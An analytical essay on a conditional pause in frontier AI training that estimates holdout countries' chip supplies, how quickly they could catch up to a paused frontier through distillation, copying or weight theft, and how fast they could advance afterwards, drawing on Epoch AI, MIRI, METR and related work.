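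Looser US export controls could greatly increase China's supply of AI compute. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that the United States would gain 31 times as much new AI compute as China in 2026 if it banned all chip exports to China and nobody smuggled any. Allowing exports of the B30A, a reduced version of Nvidia's latest chips, would cut the ratio to less than four, raising China's share of the two countries' new compute from about 3% to more than 20%. The institute also estimated that with Nvidia's previous generation of chips, Chinese laboratories could build training clusters as capable as American ones at about 50% higher cost.

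Domestic production is much smaller. The Hudson Institute, another think tank, cites estimates that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips in 2026, compared with 6.89 million for the United States. At about 2.5 H100e per B300, Huawei's output would be between 155,000 and 400,000 H100e. Even the low end would be enough for 19 training runs a year of 10²⁶ FLOP each.

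Huawei's main shortage is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor and supplies it with data. Epoch AI expects the company to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, even with stockpiled and smuggled memory. With Chinese memory alone, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Chinese memory production should then increase, but Huawei's chips would remain three to four years behind Nvidia's through 2030. Participants who wanted to limit a Chinese holdout would therefore have to control memory as well as finished chips.

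### Chips that holdouts can rent

A holdout can rent chips instead of buying them. As of April 2026, US rules generally allowed Chinese customers to rent computing power abroad, as long as the provider checked them against sanctions lists and the intended use was permitted. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 through 2025 are commercially available to rent. A training run of 10²⁶ operations spread over a year would use less than a thousandth of that capacity.

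Rented chips make it unclear whose compute counts toward the threshold. If an American cloud company joins the pause but a holdout can still train on its chips, those chips are effectively outside the pause. Participants would have to require cloud companies to identify their customers and stop large training runs, including runs that a customer divides among several providers.

A high threshold can be met only if the owners of chips outside the top laboratories also join. Epoch AI analyzed where AI compute goes and found that the top laboratories do not use most of it. If they hold less than half, an 80% threshold could not be met even if every frontier developer signed.

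The table converts these supplies into training runs. The first row follows from Epoch's statement that the 300,000 H100e in alleged smuggling cases equal about a quarter of what China bought legally or made itself.

| Supply | H100e | Runs of 10²⁶ FLOP per year |
|---|---|---|
| China's legal imports and domestic chips, through 2025 | about 1.2 million | 150 |
| Chips smuggled to China, through 2025 | 290,000 to 1.6 million | 36 to 200 |
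| Huawei's output in 2026 | 155,000 to 400,000 | 19 to 50 |
| Cloud capacity for rent worldwide | about 9 million | about 1,100 |

### How the stock changes during a five-year pause

Chips wear out, so a holdout without new supplies slowly loses capacity. Suppose China stays outside the pause with 2 million H100e and a tenth of its working chips fail each year. After five years without replacements, it would have about 1.2 million H100e, still enough for almost 150 runs of 10²⁶ FLOP a year. Wear alone would not make a holdout of this size safe before the pause ends.

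At the same failure rate, 200,000 new H100e a year would offset the losses and keep the stock at 2 million. That supply is near the low end of estimates for Huawei's 2026 output. If smuggling also continued at Epoch's median estimate for 2025 (480,000 H100e a year), the stock would double to about 4 million by the end of the pause. Stricter export controls could prevent that growth and limit the holdout's research, but they would come too late to prevent a frontier-sized training run.

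How much compute a holdout has depends heavily on when the controls begin. The compute in chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. When the total stock grows 2.6-fold in a year, about 60% of it is less than a year old. A holdout that kept pace with the market for one more year before the controls began could therefore more than double its compute. If a conditional pause is clearly approaching its threshold, a country that does not intend to join has a reason to stockpile chips while it still can.

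The holdouts' share can also change while their capacity for training stays the same. If participants keep building data centers to serve customers and the world stock doubles, a holdout with 2 million H100e falls from 10% of the total to 5%, but it can do as many training runs as before. An analyst therefore has to track the number of H100e outside the pause for all five years of the pause, even if the threshold is a percentage.

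### Why MIRI sets much lower limits

Most legal limits on training compute are too high to stop a holdout with a small share of the world's chips. The threshold in California's SB 53, for example, is 10²⁶ FLOP. IT之家 reported that McCandlish said relying on this threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules, and that Anthropic has recommended since June 2026 lowering it to 10²⁵ for large developers. A holdout with 1% of world compute could do a 10²⁵ FLOP run in a day and a half. However, Anthropic's proposal is meant to decide which models regulators should oversee, not which training a pause should prohibit.

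MIRI's proposal, by Scher and colleagues, would leave far less compute unsupervised. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and ban using more than 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further. Developers would have to report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP in advance and let inspectors monitor them. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility.

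At 40% of their rated speed, 16 H100s perform 2×10²³ FLOP a year. They would need 500 years for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Even a run at MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ would take five years, the whole length of the pause in the reference case. The same chips would reach the limit for further training of a downloaded model in six months. A tolerated share of 1% would leave 200,000 H100e outside the pause, or 12,500 clusters of this size.

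MIRI sets the limits this low because nobody knows how little compute a dangerous model would need, and better methods keep reducing the amount. If methods became a hundred times more efficient, 16 H100s running for five years could match a 10²⁶ FLOP training run from 2026. MIRI would therefore also restrict research into more efficient training.

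## Estimating how soon holdouts reach the paused frontier

While the leaders keep working, a follower can improve for years without catching up, because the leaders' models improve too. A pause holds the frontier fixed, so the follower can close the gap. L is the time this takes, measured from the start of the pause.

The lag is how long ago the leaders had models as good as the follower's best one today. A follower with a lag of six months will catch up six months into the pause if it improves as fast as the leaders did over that stretch. If it improves half as fast, it needs a year. As a formula:

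L = lag × (leaders' speed before the pause ÷ follower's speed while catching up)

The AI Futures Project estimates that American models are about four to eight months ahead of Chinese ones, but that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Catching up would take longer than the current lead because Chinese developers would have no newer American models to distil and fewer new American methods to copy. Together, these estimates imply that China would close the gap at between a third and two thirds of the speed at which American developers had been advancing. Both estimates are the group's judgments, given without calculations. Scher and colleagues' rough guess of six months for the nearest Chinese company would fit a follower that hardly slowed down.

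The reference case sets L at one year, the time a follower six months behind would need to catch up at half speed. This value suits a pause without China. If China joins, L depends on the next closest developer, which Scher and colleagues think might need a couple of years to catch up.

### How large the lag is

Epoch AI measures the lag with its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one score. Two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), run their own tests. Both track Chinese models and open-weight models (those anyone can download). These categories largely overlap, since nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight.

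| Follower and test | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese models, Epoch AI's index | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Open-weight models, Epoch AI's index | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI's tests | April 2026 | 8 months |
| GLM-5.2, CAISI's tests | June 2026 | about 6 months |
| GLM-5.2, UK AISI's hacking tests | June 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
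| GLM-5.3, Epoch AI's hacking index | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The choice of tests can change the estimated lag by half a year. DeepSeek's own figures showed V4 Pro to be about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI, which fixed its list of tests in advance and included some private ones, estimated a lag of eight months. On CAISI's private software engineering test, V4 Pro scored 44% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78%. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong analysis of 17 benchmarks, similarly found that open models were four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. A likely reason is that developers tune their models to the public tests.

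Published lags also leave out the leaders' unreleased models. The paused frontier includes those models, so the true lag is probably longer than the table shows.

The lag also differs between skills. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, beat the leading American models at building web pages and other user interfaces, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week after the release, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it far behind at hacking. On 41 security flaws in the software that runs code inside the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never took full control of its target, while the best models did so in 20 cases on average. An analyst should therefore measure L in the skills that define the danger line. If that line is help with cyberattacks, Kimi K3's skill at web design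 shows little about L.

A lag in months also doesn't show how much capability the follower has to gain. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were 8 index points behind the frontier in early 2026. It estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so 8 points is about seven months of progress at the leaders' recent speed. But Epoch AI also found that progress sped up by 90% in April 2024. A follower that could manage only the earlier pace would need about 13 months to gain the same 8 points.

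News reports in late 2026 disagreed on whether the gap between US and Chinese AI was growing. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, put the difference in performance at a record low of around 3%. That percentage can't be converted into an arrival date, because closing the last 3% on a test may take weeks or years. In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported a lag of up to nine months in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, and blamed export controls and a crackdown on distillation. At half speed, a nine-month lag would make L a year and a half.

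### Three ways to catch up with less compute

A follower's speed depends on how well it can make up for having fewer chips. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). A developer with less compute can invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods or train on the output of the leaders' models. Epoch judges each route by whether it helps the developer with less compute much more than the one with more, since equal gains would leave the tenfold gap in place.

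Inventing better methods fails the test. Scarcity does push developers to economize, and DeepSeek has produced several efficient techniques. But finding out whether a method works at scale takes large experiments, which use most of the leading companies' compute. Those companies also pay more, with junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earning about twice as much as those at DeepSeek after adjusting for the cost of living. Some inventions save more compute in larger training runs, so they favor whoever has the most chips.

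Followers can copy advances quickly. In late 2020 DeepMind unveiled AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and within seven months a small academic team had nearly reproduced it from limited public information. Several developers matched OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, within months. Much of the help comes from knowing that something is possible, because a follower can then commit its chips to it with confidence. Epoch AI still doubts that copying closes a tenfold gap. The leaders can copy too, and even a follower that understood a new method at once would need perhaps three months to train a model with it. MiniMax and Zhipu AI also spend far more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which suggests that they still have to work out a good deal themselves.

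Distillation, or training on a rival's output, is the only route to the frontier that clearly favors the side with less compute. Epoch AI guesses, on patchy evidence, that it lets a follower match a broad range of abilities with several times less compute, though probably not ten times less. It works less well as the copy gets smaller. DeepSeek's R1 model scored 71.5% on a hard science test, while smaller models distilled from it scored from 62% down to 34%. Distillation also cannot fully replace the trial and error of reinforcement learning. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises the possibility that this is why Kimi K3 was weak at hacking.

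Epoch's test is about a race in which both sides keep improving their models. In a pause, the leaders stop using new methods to train stronger models, so a method that would help both sides equally in a race brings only the follower closer to the frontier. Inventing methods is the least promising way to catch up in a race, but it becomes more useful in a pause, while the follower gradually runs out of material to copy or distill.

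### How fast a fixed capability gets cheaper

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency rises about sixfold a year. At that rate, if a frontier model takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train now, an equally capable one would take about 1.7×10²⁵ FLOP a year from now.

Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) gives the other rate: the cost of using a model to reach a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, for example, a score of 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents, a much steeper fall than the average. This rate affects how many copies of a model a holdout can afford to run once it has one. The sixfold rate is the relevant one for L, because the holdout first has to train the model.

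Suppose a small holdout has 3,200 H100e. In three months these chips can perform 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the 10²⁶ FLOP in a frontier run. If the compute needed to match the paused frontier falls sixfold a year, it will fall tenfold in about 15 months. The holdout can then start its three-month run and reach the frontier a year and a half into the pause, with 0.016% of the world's compute.

Distillation would shorten this time. If it cut the compute needed to a third, better methods would only have to reduce it by a further factor of 3.3. At a sixfold improvement a year, that would take eight months instead of 15.

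The sixfold rate comes from a period when the leaders were working at full speed, and most of the notable inventions came from the developers with the most compute. A pause that stops the leaders' research should therefore lower the rate. If efficiency rose threefold a year instead, the tenfold deficit would take 25 months to close, or 13 months with distillation. The 13-month figure is close to the AI Futures Project's one year for China, but this is partly a coincidence, because China already has enough chips for a frontier-sized run.

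### What changes when the leaders stop

Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown separate two effects of cheaper, more efficient training in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). The access effect is that more developers can afford to reach a given level of capability. The performance effect is that every developer can reach a higher level with the compute it already has. The biggest investors therefore tend to discover new capabilities first and keep their lead, even as older capabilities spread.

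Suppose a leader has 100 units of compute and a follower has 10. If efficiency triples for both, the follower can do what used to take 30 units and the leader can do what used to take 300, so the follower still has a tenth of the leader's effective compute.

A leader that has paused stays at 100. The follower rises from 10 to 30 when efficiency first triples and to 90 when it triples again, and it passes the leader soon afterwards. The pause stops the performance effect for the participants, but the access effect continues.

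Pilz, Heim and Brown argue that because large investors usually reach dangerous capabilities first, society has some time to prepare defenses before many others can build the same thing. A pause preserves that time only for capabilities the leaders have already reached, since participants can study the paused models and prepare before a holdout has a comparable one. If a holdout moved past the paused frontier, it would be the first to encounter any new dangers, and it might not tell anyone.

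The access effect also lets more holdouts reach the frontier as the pause goes on. The table shows how many H100e a developer would need to match a 10²⁶ FLOP frontier model with three months of training.

| Years into the pause | Efficiency rises sixfold a year | Efficiency doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32,000 | 32,000 |
| 1 | 5,300 | 16,000 |
| 2 | 890 | 8,000 |
| 3 | 150 | 4,000 |
| 5 | 4 | 1,000 |

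The figures at the bottom of the sixfold column are hard to believe. Efficiency is unlikely to grow sixfold a year for five years without the leaders' research, and matching the paused frontier with four chips might be impossible whatever the training methods. But even if efficiency only doubled each year, a developer with 1,000 chips could match the paused frontier by the end of the pause, and a threshold of 95% leaves a thousand times that many chips outside. No realistic limit on the compute share can therefore keep every holdout below the paused frontier for five years, so the limit has to slow holdouts down after they reach it.

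### The distillation dispute

The extent to which Chinese developers depend on American models became a diplomatic dispute in 2026. By April, Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's answers. In September, three US security agencies alleged that six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, were distilling American models on an "industrial scale" (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*).

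Chinese officials defended distillation in July talks as a standard technique, according to a November Reuters report, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. Distillation is common, and no law forbids it as such, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of use restrict using their models to build competing ones. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor among several.

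If the US official is right, Chinese progress should slow sharply once American developers stop releasing better models, and a year may be too short an estimate for L. If distillation is only one factor, Chinese developers would slow down less, and L would be closer to the measured lag of six to eight months. Both sides have an interest in promoting their own account, since the US government wants support for restrictions and Chinese companies want credit for their engineering.

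Epoch AI's estimate of a several-fold saving falls between the two accounts. In the small-holdout example, losing a threefold saving from distillation would add 7 months to L if efficiency rose sixfold a year, and 12 months if it rose threefold a year.

### Theft of model weights

Theft could cut L to almost nothing. A holdout that steals the weights of the best paused model reaches the frontier once it gets the model running, and it needs chips only to run the model and train it further. It can also distil the model as much as it likes, without a company watching for suspicious accounts.

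The AI Futures Project thinks American companies are far from secure against a determined foreign government. If they race to build much stronger models now, China may obtain those models soon after. The group therefore argues that slowing down while rapidly improving security could give the United States a larger lead later, even though China would catch up somewhat first. A pause also gives companies a fixed set of models to protect. But a thief needs to succeed only once, and the same few files remain worth stealing for the whole pause.

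Stolen weights do not show how the developer trained the model. A thief who also takes the training code and research notes learns much of this, which would help with research beyond the frontier.

### How far security can lengthen L

Participants can lengthen L by protecting their weights and research notes, and by offering their strongest models only to customers they have checked. Holdouts would then have only weaker models to distil, though the participants would lose revenue. A company can also look for accounts that send suspiciously many questions, but a patient holdout can spread its questions over many accounts and several years.

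Holdouts already have some help that can't be taken away. Any holdout can download open-weight models that are four to eight months behind the frontier, and nobody can withdraw the copies. Developers also keep the answers they have collected from other companies' models. Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens (pieces of words) are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, and that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. Researchers who have worked at a leading company also remember what worked there.

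Holdouts can also make progress on their own, which limits how long security can delay them. Even if secrecy were perfect and the small holdout's researchers could only double efficiency each year, it would close its tenfold deficit in three years and four months. A holdout with as many chips as China would not need efficiency gains to make up for a lack of training compute, so perfect secrecy would delay it only until its researchers rediscovered the missing methods.

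In the reference case, increasing L from one year to two raises the highest safe v from 0.4 to 0.5. If a holdout steals the weights on the first day, L is zero and the highest safe v is 0.33. The effect is modest because the five-year pause and one-year response leave the holdout several years to advance after catching up. L matters more in a short pause that begins close to the danger line. With a one-year pause, six months to respond and a danger line half a year's progress away, the highest safe v is 1 if holdouts need a year to catch up, but only 0.33 if they start with stolen weights.

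## Estimating how fast holdouts advance beyond the paused frontier

Once a holdout passes the paused frontier, it has nobody left to copy and has to find out for itself what works. Epoch AI thinks that only one of the three ways to make up for a lack of chips, inventing better methods and data, could take a holdout past the leaders.

Developing new AI methods takes a lot of computing power because most ideas fail. Denain and Wu, writing for Epoch AI, describe the final training run as the last step in a long and expensive exploration. A follower can skip part of this exploration because the leaders' products show which ideas worked, but a holdout that has moved beyond the paused frontier also has to spend computing power on the ideas that fail.

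Google and OpenAI, which have plenty of chips, developed modern language models, scaling laws for predicting how much a larger training run will help, and reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Still, DeepSeek developed efficient techniques with fewer chips, which shows that a shortage of compute slows invention but doesn't stop it.

### A formula for the holdouts' speed

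A simple formula for the relative speed is:

v = q × r^alpha

Here r is the holdout's research compute divided by the research compute used to advance the frontier before the pause. The compute elasticity, alpha, sets how much a shortage of research compute slows progress. The factor q accounts for the number and quality of the holdout's researchers, and equals 1 if they would match the frontier's pre-pause speed with the same compute.

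Suppose q is 1 and r is 0.01. If alpha is 0.5, the holdout advances at 0.10 times the frontier's old speed and takes ten years to make the progress the frontier used to make in one. If alpha is 0.3, its speed is about 0.25 and it takes four years. Both speeds are below the reference case's limit of 0.4. The table shows other combinations of r and alpha, all with q at 1.

| Research compute (r) | v if alpha is 0.3 | v if alpha is 0.5 | v if alpha is 0.7 |
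|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.001 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

The formula is a simplification, and it is hard to decide whose research compute to use as the denominator of r. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI has about 1.7 million H100e, based on the power capacity OpenAI has disclosed. A holdout with 200,000 H100e has 1% of the reference world stock but about 12% as much compute as OpenAI. If both use the same fraction of their chips for research, r measured against OpenAI is 0.12, and the holdout's speed at an alpha of 0.5 is 0.34.

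Comparing the holdout with all the leading developers together, instead of with the single best-equipped company, would lower r. Neither comparison is quite right, because the leaders repeat much of each other's work but also learn from it. Comparing it with the single company is more cautious.

The formula also leaves out the gains from ever larger training runs. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt estimates that about two thirds of AI progress comes from better algorithms and one third from scaling up training. A holdout with no new chips cannot keep enlarging its runs, so its long-term speed might be only two thirds of what the formula gives. It may still get one large jump, because a holdout with 5% of world compute could spend a year on a single run more than a hundred times the size of a 2026 frontier run. That would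 leave it no chips for experiments that year.

### Estimates of the compute elasticity

The ideal test of alpha would be to take away most of a lab's chips and record how much its progress slowed. Without such a test, analysts rely on expert judgment and what companies spend.

Greenblatt guesses that the speed of algorithmic research is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. With the same labor, research with a hundredth of the compute would go 13% as fast. He also finds compute exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, which would give 25% and 4%. But he trusts the formula only for changes of less than about thirtyfold, and a hundredfold reduction in compute is outside that range.

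A July note from METR (2026) contains a guess that research as a whole would go twice as fast once AI made researchers about 3.5 times as productive. Since 3.5^0.55 is about 2, this also implies an exponent of 0.55 for labor. If doubling both labor and compute doubles the speed, the exponent for compute is 0.45. Both figures for labor are judgments by people who follow the same debate, so their agreement adds less confidence than agreement between independent estimates would.

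Company budgets suggest a higher alpha. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a company divides its research budget as efficiently as possible, alpha equals the share spent on research compute. This is because a company that could get more progress per dollar from chips than from salaries would buy more chips until the advantage disappeared. The paper cites an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training models. If nearly all the rest is compute, and most of that is for experiments, alpha is around 0.6, and a holdout with a hundredth of the compute would advance at about 0.06 of the old speed.

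However, a budget share only indicates the effect of small changes in compute. A holdout that has lost access to 99% of the compute might reorganize its research completely, or some of its research might become impossible.

### Whether researchers can replace chips

How well a holdout copes with a severe shortage of computing power depends on whether more thinking can make up for fewer experiments. Researchers who choose experiments more carefully may need fewer of them, but they will still need some to test their ideas.

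Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily AI companies can substitute compute for researchers. They used 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. Compute per employee should rise more in response the easier it is to substitute. It rose by about 2.6% for each 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute. This is an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which suggests that compute and researchers are easy to substitute for each other.

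Changing one assumption reversed the result. Experiments need more compute as frontier models grow, so a second version of the estimate counted how many near-frontier experiments a company could run, rather than its raw compute. The elasticity was then −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At an elasticity of zero, extra researchers are useless without more experiments.

The table applies their estimates to a holdout with a full frontier research staff and a hundredth of the frontier's research compute. It assumes that compute and researchers each took half of the frontier's research budget before the pause. An elasticity of exactly 1 would give the same 0.10 as the formula with an alpha of 0.5.

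| Version of the estimate | Elasticity of substitution | Holdout's speed |
|---|---|---|
| Raw compute, all years | 2.58 | 0.35 |
| Raw compute, 2020 onward | 1.49 | 0.22 |
| Raw compute, with compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | 0.07 |
| Near-frontier experiments | about 0 | 0.01 |

We can't tell from the data which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company used a third as much compute for research as for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate, that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to final training runs and 90% went to experiments. An error in the ratio doesn't matter if the ratio stayed constant, but if it changed over time, the estimate for near-frontier experiments could be badly off. Cunningham and colleagues,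 who include Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive.

The two versions imply opposite policies for a small holdout. If researchers can replace chips, a holdout with limited compute still advances at perhaps a third of the frontier's speed, and participants in the pause should worry mainly about its staff. If researchers cannot replace chips, limiting a holdout to a hundredth of the frontier's chips would nearly stop even a brilliant team.

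### Methods that pay off only at large scale

Small experiments are a poor substitute for large ones if the best methods show their value only in large models. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tested how common this is in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained an LSTM (an older type of network), a modern transformer (the design behind today's language models), and a "retro" transformer without the improvements made since 2017. They then compared how much the newer designs reduced the compute needed as training runs grew. Changes that help equally at every size gave small gains in total, and a few of those changes produced most of those gains.

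According to Cunningham and colleagues' summary, the efficiency of pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, has risen about 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold a year at the frontier. At these rates, small models take about 2.3 years to make the gain that frontier-sized models make in one. A holdout confined to small models would therefore advance at about 0.44 times the leaders' speed without a pause, even if it discovered every method that they would have found.

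Holdouts with 1% of world compute could train large models, but they would have difficulty discovering which methods work in them. If they did nothing else with their chips, they could make about 25 runs of 10²⁶ FLOP a year, while OpenAI's 1.7 million H100e would allow more than 200. Scale-dependent methods therefore raise alpha for holdouts of this size. A hidden cluster of a few dozen chips could not use these methods even if someone leaked the details.

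Epoch AI warns that estimates of software progress rest on limited data and doubtful statistical assumptions, and that relaxing some assumptions could change some estimates nearly tenfold. It also suggests that most of what analysts call algorithmic progress may come from better training data. That would favor a holdout with few chips but plenty of money, because paying experts to write and check practice problems takes less computing power than testing a new architecture at full size. Alpha would then be lower than the experiments with network designs suggest.

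### How much a few dozen recruits could add

There seems to be no reliable public count of the people who can advance the frontier. MIRI calls the group "relatively small" without giving a number. Company headcounts are a poor guide because they include sales and support staff.

Many of these people work for American companies, which keep them partly by paying more. According to Epoch AI, the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay. But some researchers do leave for companies with less compute, such as those who moved from OpenAI to Mistral in France.

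Recruits matter more when progress depends on fewer people. Suppose 2,000 equally able researchers were advancing the frontier and a holdout has 200. With the labor exponent of 0.55, q is 0.28, and recruiting 40 more researchers raises it only to 0.31. But suppose progress depends mainly on people who can tell which large experiments are worth running, and that the frontier had 200 of them and the holdout has 20. Recruiting 40 more such people would triple the holdout's number and raise q from 0.28 to 0.52.

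With a compute exponent of 0.45, preventing those 40 moves would slow the holdout as much as taking away about three quarters of its research chips. Recruits from a leading laboratory also remember which experiments failed, so the holdout doesn't have to repeat them.

A pause makes recruiting easier for holdouts, because many frontier researchers can no longer do the work they were hired to do. Some will move to safety research or to products based on existing models. Others may want to continue frontier work, and a holdout that failed to hire them before the pause could now offer them that chance.

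### MIRI's ban on helping research abroad

MIRI's proposal would make it illegal for people and companies from participating countries to fund, host, supervise, teach, publish, equip or otherwise enable banned AI research anywhere. The ban would still apply to researchers who moved abroad, and they would risk arrest for breaking it. Governments would discourage people with sensitive knowledge from traveling to countries outside the agreement. Inspectors would interview researchers, auditors would work inside selected organizations, and anyone who exposed a violation could get whistleblower protection and asylum. The proposal would also fund jobs in safer research for former AI developers, which would make them more expensive for a holdout to hire.

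A ban on researchers leaving would be hard to enforce. A participating country can prosecute a researcher who returns, but it can do little about one who settles permanently in a country that refuses to extradite. Chinese citizens who work at American companies could go home. A conditional pause also gives researchers warning, so a ban that begins with the pause might cause them to leave while it is still legal.

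The ban on teaching and publishing would also have drawbacks for safety. To judge a developer's claims about its models, outside scientists need to know how it trained them, and secrecy would leave them with less to examine. Other governments might respond to American secrecy by spending more on their own research. The AI Futures Project's Plan A takes nearly the opposite approach and keeps research open, although this helps holdouts that already have chips.

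The funded jobs avoid most of these objections and might provide much of the benefit. If a laboratory's key people number in the hundreds, paying them all well for five years would cost very little compared with what the leading companies spend on compute. Even without the recruits, a holdout could eventually make up for its lack of chips with better algorithms, but MIRI expects this to take many years for a country with little compute.

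### When AI does the research

Automated research makes the supply of research labor depend on chips. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months, according to Cunningham and colleagues. If AI did all the work of researchers, a developer with a hundredth of the chips could run only a hundredth as many copies of the same model. It would then be short of both labor and experiments, so it would advance at 0.01 times the speed of a fully automated frontier, rather than 0.10 times.

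But v compares the holdout's speed with the frontier's speed before the pause, when people still did much of the research. A holdout can therefore speed up without more chips by automating more of its work during the pause.

Suppose a holdout is advancing at a speed of 0.10 when it passes the frontier, and AI does nearly all of its research labor. Suppose also that better software lets the same chips do twice as much of this work each year. With a labor exponent of 0.55, the holdout's speed rises by 46% a year and reaches 0.46 after four years. Over five years it makes 1.5 years' worth of progress, compared with half a year at a constant speed. Its average speed is 0.30, within the reference limit of 0.4. A holdout that began at 0.15 would average 0.45 and reach the danger line too soon.

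This example ignores two things that could slow the holdout, one of which is that some tasks may still need people. The model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats research tasks as complements, so a shortage of people for the tasks only they can do slows the rest of the research. The model leaves out shortages of compute for experiments, so it gives no estimate of alpha.

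The other is that new ideas become harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues calculate what it would take for AI progress to keep accelerating without more staff or chips, which is roughly the situation of a holdout cut off from new supplies. They estimate that a given percentage increase in research effort eventually produces about the same percentage increase in algorithmic efficiency, since both have tripled each year. Each 2.7-fold gain in efficiency adds about 6.5 points to a model's score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. For the acceleration to sustain itself, each extra point must therefore make research at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, more productive.

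They roughly estimate that the actual gain has been 9% per point since coding agents appeared. If that is right, a holdout with fixed chips and staff would gradually slow down after passing the frontier, and v would fall during the pause. If the gain were above 15% per point, v would rise. They stress that both figures are uncertain and that the gain per point has been increasing.

### Why Anthropic and Google DeepMind reported different speeds

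METR's November assessment of Anthropic is the most detailed outside evidence on how much AI already speeds up research. It found that progress was about twice as fast as before. METR mainly measured how fast Anthropic's scores rose on the company's own version of the Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR also held about fifteen interviews with employees and looked at data on training compute, headcount and AI use.

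Other ways of analyzing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR said the gap might exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the evaluators were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. But a company can also speed up its research by giving researchers more compute for experiments. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a company has a strong incentive to do this when its researchers become more productive. Accounting for this extra compute reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

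Under Greenblatt's exponents, if AI doubles the amount of research labor and the company doubles its research compute to match, research goes twice as fast. The extra labor alone would make it only 46% faster. A holdout that catches up with the frontier gets models good enough to provide that labor, but it can't run twice as many experiments without more chips. If Tadepalli is right, the holdout would get less than half of the speed-up Anthropic has had.

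In October, by contrast, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own work, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organizational investment.

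The two findings can both be true because they concern different companies and different indexes. METR's lower figure for all developers suggests that Anthropic may have sped up more than most of its rivals. METR attributed most of Anthropic's faster progress to AI, while DeepMind attributed a strong model to investment. Tadepalli's argument shows how hard it is to separate the effects of AI and investment when both grow together. A steady index does not rule out help from AI, because progress might have slowed without it.

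DeepMind's account changed within weeks: in an interview published on November 29, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building new models a major factor in recent quality gains and faster releases (Faisal 2026, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*). Google had released four versions of Gemini 4 in five weeks. He was describing quality and release dates rather than the capability index, so the interview does not directly contradict the October figures.

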